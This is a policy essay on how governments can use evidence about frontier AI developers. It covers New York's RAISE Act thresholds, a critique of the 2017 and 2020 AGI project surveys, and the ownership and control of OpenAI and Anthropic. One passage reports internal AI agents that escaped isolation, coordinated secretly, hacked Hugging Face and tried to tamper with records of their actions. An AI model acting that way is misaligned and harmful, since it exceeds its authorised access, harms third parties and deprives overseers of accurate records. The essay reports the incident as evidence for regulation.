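# Using evidence from frontier AI projects in present-day policy decisions

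## What observing AI projects can tell a policymaker

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Several companies say they are trying to build it. Governments have to decide how to treat these companies while nobody knows whether or when they will succeed, or what would follow. Tests of the AI models are some help, and so is project evidence, meaning observations of the organisation building them: who owns it, how much computing power it has, what it promises, and what happens inside it.

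New York State recently had to decide which AI companies to regulate. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by then. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says the original version defined a "large developer" as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models) for such training. The amended version uses revenue instead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's note, gives the new threshold as $500 million a year, the same as California's.

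The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model for which it has used or intends to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it) together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Coverage therefore depends on the company's past and planned use of compute, its revenue and who controls it, none of which a policymaker could learn by testing its models.

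A revenue threshold can exempt a well-funded developer from many of the Act's duties. Suppose a start-up has two billion dollars from investors, no product, and a training run under way that will pass 10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer, but it is not a large one because it has no revenue. It therefore need not publish a safety framework (a policy stating which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them), file a list of its owners, or send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models in-house. It must publish a basic report only when it releases a model to outsiders. It would still have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the Act's clause on civil penalties names only large developers. The old spending test would have covered this company once it had finished the model, if training cost more than $100 million.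 Whether the gap is serious depends on whether such companies exist, which again requires evidence about projects.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests drawing the line differently, with the strictest reporting and auditing falling on companies whose AI systems are at the frontier of AI research and development (R&D) or past some threshold of skill at it. To apply that rule, a regulator would need information held mostly inside the companies.

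### Describing the present, guessing at the future

The case for collecting such facts goes back to *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), the first survey of AGI projects made for policy purposes. In the newsletter announcing it, Seth Baum, then executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, complained that work on AGI risk, including his own institute's, had been "largely disconnected from the actual state of affairs in AGI R&D". People had been arguing about how to govern AGI projects without checking how many there were or which countries they were in.

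*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) argues that AGI may be many years off, so writing about it will always be somewhat speculative, but work towards it is already under way and anyone can observe it. What they find can guide today's decisions and give some "insight into what future R&D might look like".

An observation can guide a decision about the present if it is accurate and recent, even if it doesn't help predict the future. For example, if a company that trains models above New York's threshold earned $600 million last year, the state can treat it as a large developer whatever happens to AI in 2035. A proposal for university review boards is more useful if many AGI projects are in universities, and a purely national law is less useful if half the projects are abroad.

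Forecasting also requires assuming that today's projects, or others like them, will still be the important ones later, that their owners and aims will not change much, and that we know how those features affect what happens. Fitzgerald and colleagues draw, for example, on a game-theoretic model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the danger from a race to AGI rises with the number of competing projects and with how closely matched they are. An observer can count projects, but inferring the level of danger from that count requires accepting the model, which assumes, among other things, a uniform spread of ability across projects.

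The 2020 survey was more useful for identifying the main projects of its time than for predicting later leaders. The four largest projects in it were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic brain-research projects in Lausanne. An official could have used that list with some confidence to decide whom to invite to a meeting in 2020. As a forecast of who would lead the field in 2026, it would have been right about two of the four and would have missed Anthropic, which did not yet exist.

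This argument started from the assumption that AGI was distant, which may no longer hold. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If something like that is right, forecasting from current projects arguably becomes easier, because the companies now under observation are more likely to be the ones that matter, but there is also less time to correct a mistake. In either case, governments must make some decisions now or within about two years, before they know how AI will develop, and people disagree about how far to act on evidence this incomplete.

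### Who counts as a developer

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in how capable the system must be. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that an AI can be general without being very sophisticated, and they distinguish AGI from human-level AI and from superintelligence, which would significantly exceed human intelligence. Under a loose definition, today's chatbots may already qualify as AGI. New York's legislators avoided this problem by leaving AGI out of the Act's definitions and counting arithmetic operations instead.

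That count is also only one way to define a frontier developer. The term ordinarily means an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Because the statute's threshold of 10^26 operations is fixed, companies well behind the leaders will pass it as computing gets cheaper, and an unusually efficient company might one day join the leaders without passing it.

In late 2026 the American leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists flagship releases from all three within ten days: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, and the last of Google's Gemini 4 line on the 18th. Meta is also a leader by number of models released. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an Indian newspaper report, counts seven from Meta this year and fourteen from OpenAI. The Grok models come from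 the company previously known as xAI, which Head Topics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*, a news aggregator's summary, calls SpaceXSI. In China, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, and DeepSeek is another major developer. Amazon and Microsoft are building their own models, as Shivam (2026) reports in *AI in 2026*, but Apple will base its future models on Google's, so even a very large technology company is not necessarily a frontier developer.

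### Four kinds of evidence

Project evidence falls into four kinds, which bear on different decisions.

| Kind | What it consists of | Near-term decisions it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal form, owners, affiliates, country, military or government ties | Which law reaches the project; whether national rules are enough or a treaty is necessary; whom a regulator can hold responsible |
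| Resources | Compute, money, staff | Where to set a size threshold; which projects deserve most of a small regulator's time |
| Plans | Stated goals, dated targets, safety frameworks and other pledges | How soon rules must be ready; whether voluntary pledges can stand in for law |
| Conduct | How the company uses its own models, what goes wrong, what safety work it does, which pledges it keeps | Who should face stricter reporting, outside auditors or penalties |

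Plans and conduct have separate rows because a company can publish an excellent safety framework and ignore it. Some items could go in either row (a framework is a plan, but publishing one is an act), and the choice matters little.

The 2017 and 2020 surveys recorded a lot about how projects were organised but little about what they did, mainly whether they released their code and worked on safety. At the time, projects did less that was of interest to record. Chan and colleagues, writing when AI systems already produce most of the code inside the leading companies, want governments to collect much more information about what companies do, such as what fraction of research contributions comes from AI, how a company decides to widen its staff's use of a new model, and what incidents its internal systems have caused.

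New York will gather some evidence of every kind. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section on registration, requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns five percent or more of it, and the state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. The list will be useful, but it will give only a minimum count of developers, because it will omit any company that should file and doesn't.

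### What model tests leave out

Researchers test a model by setting it tasks and scoring the results. Information about the company is not a good substitute for these tests when a policymaker needs to know what a model can do. A regulator could read every contract and payslip at a developer and still not know whether its newest model can help someone make a biological weapon. Fitzgerald and colleagues measured the size of projects because they could not measure capacity. They warned that size might be a misleading proxy, because capacity also depends on talent, management and whether the technical approach works, which experts disagree about.

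A score describes a model, but many policy decisions are about the people who control it. Suppose two companies each train a model that is very good at AI research, and the models get the same score. One company sells access to everybody. The other keeps the model for its own staff and uses it to develop a successor. A policymaker would want to treat these cases differently, but can't tell from the scores how the companies use their models or what they plan to do next.

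Pace is hard to read from tests as well, because developers use their models internally first. By the time an outside tester gets hold of a model, the company may have moved on to another. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that no test of a released model could have produced: the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision went from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. (The figure is self-reported, meaning that Anthropic measured and published it with no outside check.)

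A test also cannot show who could stop the work, because that depends on who appoints the board, who can dismiss the chief executive, and which government has jurisdiction over the data centres.

A single event can supply evidence about both models and the projects that develop them. In July 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 of its internal AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This behaviour is alarming as evidence about the models. The event also shows that one of the best-resourced developers in the world ran more than a thousand agents at once behind barriers that failed. A regulator deciding whether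 to require outside inspection of internal testing needs this evidence about the project at least as much as the evidence about the models.

### Would we see this anyway?

Much project evidence comes from the projects, which have reasons to look good. There is a simple question to put to any piece of it: would we expect to see this even if the claim were false? If so, the observation is weak support for the claim, however impressive it sounds. (The question has a numerical form, a ratio of two probabilities, but the verbal one does most of the work.)

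A company's statement on its website that it puts the public interest ahead of profit is weak evidence that it does, because a company that cared only about profit would probably write the same thing. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that few corporate projects named profit as a goal, and they sensibly did not conclude that few were seeking it.

The question also applies when a survey finds no evidence of a project. The 2020 survey found no large government AGI projects and suggested that no government was then aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. But governments classify military research, and the survey used only published sources, so its findings would have been much the same if a secret programme had existed. The suggestion may well have been true, but the survey was not a good way to test it.

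A change in the law can change how much a policymaker can learn from an observation. While safety frameworks were voluntary, a company's choice to publish one was some evidence that it was careful. From January, every large developer covered by New York's Act must publish one, so readers will have to look at the contents to tell careful companies from careless ones. The Act also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which ought to make company statements more believable, but the maximum fine for a first violation is only $1 million, down from $10 million before the amendment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, puts Anthropic's revenue at a rate of $81 billion a year, or about $1 million every six and a half minutes. Damage to its reputation would probably worry the company more than the fine.

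Admissions are stronger evidence. OpenAI published its own account of the Hugging Face break-in, and a company has little apparent reason to announce that its agents hacked another firm if they had not. The account is therefore good evidence that the break-in happened, but much weaker evidence that nothing else did. A clean incident record is also weak evidence that nothing happened, because New York's 72-hour reporting period begins only when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company that seldom looks for incidents will therefore have few to report.

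## Surveying the projects and checking the survey

A government that wants to regulate AGI projects, or just meet with them, needs a list of them. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published lists in 2017 and 2020. For the second, the researchers also searched again for projects that had been active in 2017, so readers can work out how many the first list missed.

### Finding the projects

For the first survey, Baum drew on eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings, eleven technical surveys, two online lists of projects, and keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar. These are good places to find academics. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues read the newer journal issues and proceedings, and also used Crunchbase (a company database), GitHub (a code-sharing website), and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They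 did most of the work between June and September and searched only in English.

A project counted as active in 2020 if it had shown any sign of activity since the start of 2018, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. It didn't have to show progress, because a company might do its research in private. The three-year window suits academic projects, which can go a long time between papers, but it also keeps defunct projects on the list. The 72 projects include Uber AI Labs, which Uber had already shut down, and Brain2Bot, a Nevada start-up whose founder ran it from 2015 to 2019.

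A harder question was which AI research counts as work on AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning (training large neural networks on data, the technique behind today's chatbots) unless the group explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. They did this because there were too many deep-learning groups to examine one by one, and experts disagreed about whether the technique could ever lead to AGI. Including them all would also have let them dominate the survey and produced "the unremarkable finding that there is a lot of active deep learning work".

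The surveyors included OpenAI and DeepMind because both said they wanted AGI. They excluded Google Brain, a separate AI group at Google, as "not sufficiently focused on AGI", even though its researchers had worked with DeepMind on the subject. They also searched seven large technology companies carefully, including Alibaba, Amazon and Apple, and found no AGI projects at any of them. Another 39 projects claimed to be working on AGI but showed little sign of doing so, and some may have used the term to attract attention. The surveyors listed these 39 projects in an appendix but did not count them.

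### Turning websites into data

The surveyors then coded seven attributes of each project, sorting what they had read into categories they could count.

| Attribute | Coding rule | Result for the 72 projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Up to two types per project | 39 at least partly in private corporations, 15 in academic institutions, 6 in public corporations, 6 in nonprofits, 3 in government, 7 in none |
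| Open-source code | "Yes" if any AGI-related code is online, "restricted" if the project gives it out on request | 33 yes, 5 restricted, 34 no |
| Military connection | "Yes" for any funding or collaboration, even on basic research; "no" only if the project says it has none | 9 yes, 2 no, 61 unknown |
| Country | Where the project's leadership works, with partner countries recorded separately | 32 led from the US, 5 from China, 4 from the UK, 29 from elsewhere, 2 unknown |
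| Stated goals | Explicit statements by the project or its team only; several goals allowed | 38 benefiting humanity, 26 advancing knowledge, 3 profit, 11 mentions of other goals, 18 with none found |
| Engagement on safety | "Active" for dedicated efforts, "moderate" for acknowledging the issue, "dismissive" for rejecting it | 18 active, 12 moderate, 4 dismissive, 38 unknown |
| Size | Approximate full-time staff working on AGI, adjusted for funding, publications and the like | 30 small (up to 5), 23 small-medium (5 to 15), 13 medium (15 to 30), 2 medium-large (30 to 50), 4 large (50 or more) |

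The survey classified OpenAI, for example, as both a nonprofit and a private corporation, because in 2019 OpenAI had set up a company that capped investors' profits. The survey counted the project as open-source because some of its code was on GitHub. It also listed OpenAI as a large US project that was active on safety and aimed to benefit humanity, with unknown military connections.

Some of the rules give odd results. A company counts as seeking profit only if it says so, and the surveyors had to judge what counts as saying so. They coded the Finnish company Curious AI as seeking profit because it promised customers savings and new business opportunities on its homepage. They coded the goals of another start-up, Cognitive Science & Solutions, as unspecified, though it wrote that it had no shortage of opportunities to "monetize our technology". I would have coded these two the other way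 round. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that the coding of goals was especially open to interpretation, and they print the evidence for each judgment so that readers can assess it themselves.

"Nine projects with military connections" sounds more alarming than it was, because the rule for counting them was deliberately broad. A brain-inspired AI centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences was included because its researchers had written a paper with the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, though a joint paper was normally too slight a link to qualify as a partnership. Six of the others were university projects, most of them funded by American military research agencies.

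"Active on safety" covered a similar range. It applied to DeepMind, which was running long-term safety research with OpenAI, and to Leabra, a university project that models the brain, because of a paper containing "some initial ideas" for making such systems safer. Most projects did not count as active on safety even by this generous standard, but for 38 of the 72 the surveyors had found too little information to judge.

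### From 45 projects to 72

Nearly all of the 60% rise in the headline count of AGI projects over three years came from better searching.

Of the 39 projects on the 2020 list that weren't on the 2017 list, 15 had started after 2017. The other 24 were already running in 2017, but Baum had missed them, along with a small project that had stopped by 2020. At least 70 projects were therefore active in 2017, and he had found 45 (64%) of them. Over the next three years, 13 of the 70 stopped and 15 new ones started, leaving 72 active in 2020. On these figures, the field grew by 3%.

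The figures that Fitzgerald and colleagues give for their search methods allow a second check. Crunchbase, GitHub and readers' suggestions, which the 2017 survey had not used, supplied 26 of the 39 additions. Without those sources, the 2020 list would have had 46 projects, almost the same as the 45 in 2017.

Three percent is probably a little too low, though, because of six projects that nobody could have found in 2017. Three founders set up Mind Simulation, a Russian laboratory, in 2014, but its website did not appear until 2020. The other five were also active in 2017 and had no website until later. The surveyors dated the websites using the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages, and took the founding dates from the projects' own accounts. Some founders may have been keeping quiet while developing a product, and others may not have got round to making a website.

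The corrected figure for 2017 includes these six because they had become visible by 2020. The 2020 figure has not been corrected in the same way, though some projects active that year must also have been hidden. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest there may have been about six. Adding six to the 2020 figure gives 78 projects against 70, a rise of 11%. Leaving the hidden projects out of both years gives 72 against 64, a rise of 12.5%. If the number of hidden projects stayed roughly constant, which nobody knows, growth of about a tenth is a better estimate than 3%.

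The same correction also changes the apparent mix of projects. The first column of figures below uses the 2020 coding rules for the original 45 projects, so changes in the rules don't explain the differences between the columns.

| | 2017, original list | 2017, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| At least partly in private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At least partly academic | 20 | 21 | 15 |
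| Some code openly available | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| State a goal of benefiting humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Large | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The corrected number of private companies rose from 32 to 39 in three years, an increase of 22%. Comparing only the first and last columns gives more than a threefold increase. All 14 projects that the surveyors found through Crunchbase, a database of companies, were private corporations. If they had added a database of university grants instead, they might have reported a sharp rise in academic AGI research.

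Fitzgerald and colleagues separate the two effects in their results, but in their executive summary they still warn about "the proliferation of corporate projects since 2017", although most of that proliferation happened before 2017. Baum words this better in his web summary of the 2020 survey, where he describes a proliferation "relative to the 2017 survey".

The decline in academic projects is better supported, because it appears with or without the correction. It happened mostly because project leaders left their projects. One retired, and others went to companies or took up different AI research.

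### Which projects were easiest to miss

The overall detection rate of 64% is an average, so some projects may have been more likely than others to be on the list. Comparing the size figures for the original and corrected lists gives a separate rate for each size of project.

| Size | Active in 2017 | On the original list | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| Small-medium | 21 | 12 | 57% |
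| Medium | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| Medium-large or large | 6 | 6 | 100% |

Baum had missed more than half of the small projects but only one project with more than about 15 staff, a New York company founded that same year. Large organisations are hard to overlook because they publish papers, attract journalists and put up websites.

Whether a list missing a third of the projects is good enough therefore depends on the decision. The 2017 list was nearly complete for an official choosing which companies to inspect. It was worse for a diplomat working out which countries an AGI treaty would have to cover, because leaving out a single small project can mean leaving out a country. The corrected list includes six more countries than the original.

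The 100% figure comes from comparing one survey with another that used much the same definition of an AGI project, the same language and only published sources. The comparison can't reveal a large project that both surveys missed for the same reason, such as a secret military programme. Both probably also missed some Chinese projects because they searched mainly in English, although Fitzgerald and colleagues found one Chinese programmer's project on GitHub and read about it through Google Translate.

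The most important omissions turned out to be neither secret nor foreign. The surveyors looked at Google Brain's public website, for example, but left the project out because of their rule on deep learning.

### What happened to the largest projects

Two of the four projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues coded as large have closed. The Human Brain Project, a European research consortium that received about a billion dollars over ten years from the European Commission, finished in 2023. Blue Brain, at the Swiss university EPFL, finished at the end of 2024. Neither built an AGI, and it isn't clear that either was trying to. Blue Brain's stated goal was to simulate a mouse brain.

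They were on the list because the surveyors counted any computer simulation of a whole brain as a type of AGI, whether or not the project used the term. Deep-learning groups, however, had to say that they wanted AGI. The two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne might well have been left out under that stricter test, while Google Brain would have had a strong claim to inclusion under the looser one. The surveyors could defend each rule on its own, but together the rules favoured neuroscience over deep learning, which went on to dominate the field.

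In 2023, Google merged DeepMind, one of the four largest AGI projects of 2020, with Google Brain, which was not an AGI project. The combined group, Google DeepMind, makes the Gemini models. Google researchers, several of them in Google Brain, published the transformer design in 2017, the year of the first survey. Nearly all of today's leading language models use it.

OpenAI is now one of the leading developers. Its entry in the survey records the new company and a billion dollars from Microsoft, but doesn't mention the language model GPT-3. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, just as the surveyors were starting to collect data. The model was strong evidence that making such models larger would make them much more capable, but none of the survey's seven attributes covered that kind of fact.

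The survey has a mixed record on the companies that matter now. In 2026 nine companies either lead the field or are building large models of their own: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the company that began as xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Amazon and Microsoft. Four of them were on the 2020 list in some form, although Meta (then Facebook) was included only through CommAI, a medium-sized research project. The surveyors looked at Alibaba and Amazon and ruled them out, but a better definition could have included both. They could not have found Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek, because none of the three existed yet.

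### Counting every project as one

In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that there had been "little change" in the field since 2017. Their count supports this conclusion, but it gives OpenAI the same weight as a GitHub page that one person maintains in their spare time, and the survey includes several such pages.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose each project's staff is in the middle of its size band and each of the four largest has 100 people (the surveyors say that the largest teams had more than that). The 30 small projects, which are 42% of the list, then employ about 7% of the staff, while the four largest, which are 6% of the list, employ at least 37%. A figure such as "about half of the projects publish open-source code" therefore mainly describes small projects.

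A count of changes over time also gives major and minor changes equal weight. The surveyors found 46 places where a project's coding differed between the two surveys. One was OpenAI's move from a pure nonprofit to a partly for-profit structure, which made it possible to raise the enormous sums it has raised since. Another was that the Icelandic project AERA no longer had a Swiss partner on its record.

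AERA may not have changed, because the surveyors had tightened the rule on partners. Of the 46 differences, 22 came from changes in the projects, 18 from changes in the coding rules, and 6 from correcting mistakes in the first survey, so more than half of the apparent change was in how people had coded the projects. Anyone comparing two editions of any survey should ask for this breakdown, which few surveys give.

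Counting every project equally suits some questions, but not the question of how dangerous a race to AGI would be. The surveyors counted projects partly because of the theory that such a race becomes more dangerous with more competitors. But a one-person project hardly competes with OpenAI. If the theory is right, the danger depends on the number of projects near the front, which in 2020 was certainly far below 72.

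### The policy conclusions in 2026

The surveyors' advice on policy has lasted better than their list.

The survey suggested that the concentration of its 72 projects in the US and its allies could make international policy much easier. The leading companies are now even more concentrated, since most of them are American. US law could reach OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft without any treaty. But the US may not use that power, and because the companies are so concentrated, other governments can't easily make up for it if the US declines to act.

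The conclusion has aged less well for China. In 2020 the five China-led projects were mostly small, and the US was involved in six of the nine projects with any Chinese presence, which suggested cooperation more than rivalry to Fitzgerald and colleagues. Today an agreement between the US and its allies would leave out Alibaba and DeepSeek. Baum was more cautious in 2017, and his warning that some of the small Chinese projects belonged to large organisations that could expand them quickly was more useful than the count.

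The surveyors also said that the growing number of corporate projects made corporate governance urgent. Their conclusion was right, since all nine of the organizations above are businesses, but their reasoning was weaker. It relied heavily on the 29 private corporations that were new to the 2020 list, none of which is among the nine. A policymaker could have reached the same conclusion with less effort by ignoring the start-ups and looking only at who owned DeepMind and who was funding OpenAI.

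The idea I find most impressive in both surveys is Baum's point that if research towards AGI also makes money in the short term, companies will do more of it and will resist rules that restrict it. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues saw only hints of this. Anthropic's revenue, now about $81 billion a year, is much more than a hint. Revenue isn't profit, and a company can sell a great deal at a loss, but revenue does give a company something to protect. The surveys identified an important variable years before it became large, although neither measured it.

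The advice about universities is now much less useful. Baum wanted review boards to evaluate risky academic research, and in 2020 the surveyors still saw a "smaller but still significant" role for them. No university is now among the leading developers, and the two largest academic projects have closed, so review boards would cover very little of the work that worries people. The surveyors had already said that academic governance could become relatively insignificant if the decline continued.

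They also worried that open-source code would let anyone, anywhere, do AGI research. That was reasonable when the typical project was a few people with a clever design. It matters less now that a leading model takes something like 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, since anyone using the code to train one would also need a data centre. The greater concern now is the release of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because someone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. The 2020 coding rules didn't distinguish between releasing code and releasing weights, so a project that published a few tools would have got the same "yes" as one that published its best model.

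The 2020 survey found only three projects in government institutions and predicted that states would act mainly as regulators. States do regulate, and the leading developers are still private. But sorting projects by institution misses governments that buy advanced AI. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Under the survey's rules, all four would now count as having military connections, whereas in 2020 neither OpenAI nor Google's DeepMind did. The contracts don't show that any military is seeking AGI for strategic advantage, but the survey's finding that military involvement was mostly small grants to academics is now out of date.

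The advice to concentrate on the largest projects was sound, and New York's law follows the same principle, but the surveyors measured size by staff numbers. A regulator who took the advice literally in 2020 and used those figures would have spent half of the available time on brain simulation in Lausanne. Computing power would have been a better measure because it bears more directly on what a deep-learning project can build, but projects seldom published it.

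The surveyors' hopes for cooperation have fared worst. They saw shared staff, shared parent companies and joint safety research as signs of a community working together, and thought a dangerous race might be avoidable. It might still be, but November's run of flagship releases looks a lot like competition. Former colleagues can also become rivals. A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, and the survey's approach would have counted that shared history as a link between the two projects.

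### How to do the survey now

The 2020 survey is six years old, so a policy paper should not present its figure of 72 projects as current. Much of its method is worth keeping in a new survey, including publishing the evidence for every judgment, re-coding the old data under the new rules, and separating real change from the effects of better searching.

The survey's inclusion rule needs the most work. Projects had to say they wanted AGI, which excluded Google Brain and Amazon. That test would also have admitted dozens of start-ups if the surveyors hadn't asked for signs of actual research as well. It would work worse today, when a company loses nothing by saying that it is building AGI. A better rule would include any organisation that trains general-purpose models above some amount of computing power, whatever it says about its aims. The survey could list organisations that declare an AGI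 goal but use little computing power in a separate table, so that they don't distort the totals.

That would make the survey less broad. Fitzgerald and colleagues mention that a small, underfunded group might get lucky and build AGI first, and a survey based on computing power would miss it. I think this risk is acceptable, because a small group that started to succeed would soon need a great deal of computing power, and the survey would then pick it up. For someone who expects AGI to come from a new idea that needs little computing, the long list of small projects is still the right one.

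Three years is also too long between editions. Several of the leading companies of 2026 went from nothing to the front of the field in about that time. An annual survey that tested whether each project had been active in the past twelve months would add new entrants and drop inactive projects sooner. It would also be much less work than it sounds. If the main list held 30 organisations instead of 72, the surveyors could spend more than twice as long on each.

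Whoever runs the survey should search in Chinese as well as English. Two people should code each project independently and publish how often they disagreed. A 10% rise in the number of projects active on safety means little if two careful coders would disagree on 20% of the projects. The survey should report results both as counts and weighted by computing power, so readers can see whether a trend comes from the leading projects or the small ones.

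Surveyors can also estimate how many projects they have missed, without waiting three years, by comparing their list with one that someone else made in a different way, such as a government register. Suppose a register names 20 companies that meet a certain definition. Surveyors using the same definition find 30 companies, including 12 of the 20 on the register, or 60%. If they found 60% of all the companies, the true total is about 50. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake.

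The estimate assumes that companies on the register are no easier to find than others, but they usually are easier, because large, well-known companies tend to appear on every list. The method will then overstate the share of companies the surveyors have found and give too low a total. In 2017 it would have been little help with the six projects that had no website, since a project that stays off one list probably stays off the other. New York's list of registered developers will at least give surveyors a comparison for the largest companies, whose omission would matter most.

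## Establishing who owns and controls a project

Once a government has a list of AI projects, it needs to know who makes the decisions at each one. If an official asks a company to delay a release, somebody there has the authority to agree, and somebody else may be able to overrule them. Neither is necessarily the chief executive or the largest shareholder.

### Which facts matter

A company's legal form determines whose interests its directors must consider. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, those who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. People harmed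 by an AI system can't sue to enforce the balance unless they also own enough stock.

Control of the board usually matters more than legal form, because the board hires and dismisses the chief executive. An official should also ask who can stop a release and, separately, who can stop a training run, because a committee that can only block releases can't prevent a company from training a dangerous model and using it in-house.

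Outsiders can also influence a project. A cloud provider may be able to cut off a developer's computing power, and a parent company can replace the developer's managers. A military contract gives a government some influence, though perhaps less than it wants. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026), for example, mentions a conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the company's models can be used.

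The evidence on these questions is scattered over several kinds of document.

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, from a company registry | Share classes, voting rights, how to change them | Side agreements, and usually who holds the shares |
| Share-offering documents and annual filings | Main holders, directors, large contracts, risks | Anything too small to matter to investors |
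| Agreements with state attorneys general | Promises that a state can enforce | Whether the company keeps them |
| Court records | Sworn testimony, private messages | Sealed material, and whatever neither side asked for |
| Public procurement records | Agencies, dates and contract values | Classified work and many subcontracts |

### OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Foundation's stake was about a quarter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, a personal-finance article, puts Microsoft's at roughly 27%, so Microsoft may have owned slightly more of the company than the nonprofit in charge of it. The Foundation's control comes from its right to appoint and remove the company's directors. (OpenAI has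 raised $122 billion since then, so both stakes have probably shrunk.)

The best evidence on who decides about safety comes from OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged its restructuring in court. Under the agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This is much stricter than the usual duty to balance the mission against those interests.

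The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can stop a release, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. It can also "oversee and review" the development of OpenAI's technology, but this does not necessarily include the power to stop a training run. The committee's head, Zico Kolter, is a machine-learning professor who also attends the company's board meetings.

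Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition requiring that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board. The deadline passed in late October 2026, and anyone can check compliance by comparing the two boards' lists of directors. Two is a low minimum, however, because if the other directors sit on both boards, most of the nonprofit's directors are supervising themselves.

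The two states can also watch for later changes. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice before restricting the nonprofit's governance rights, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, and the states have reserved the right to go to court. Senior people from the company must report to them every quarter on progress towards the mission. But a state can agree to relax its conditions. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked for that.

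### Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of five people with no financial stake in the company who elect some of its directors. According to an older article in The Information, the Trust elected one of five directors, but it now elects four of seven.

Outsiders took a long time to learn how secure the powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust were. In 2023 the Trust's designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that a supermajority of stockholders could check the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, and that stockholders could apparently abolish the Trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* then reported on the company's charter, obtained from the State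 of Delaware. The charter contained the voting thresholds for changing the Trust, but little else that was both new and important. A regulator should still request a copy of the charter first, because it is cheap and doesn't require the company's cooperation.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share offering, made the structure much clearer when it appeared on 26 October. The Trust's special stock lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders gets one share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to vote that share, so four of them should be enough to decide.

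The founders own far less of the company than those votes suggest. The holdings Financial Express lists for them add up to about 1.7 billion shares. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only shares already issued, and $1.5 trillion including those it may still have to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That implies between 13 and 18 billion shares, so the founders together own about 9% to 13% of the company, or less than 2% each.

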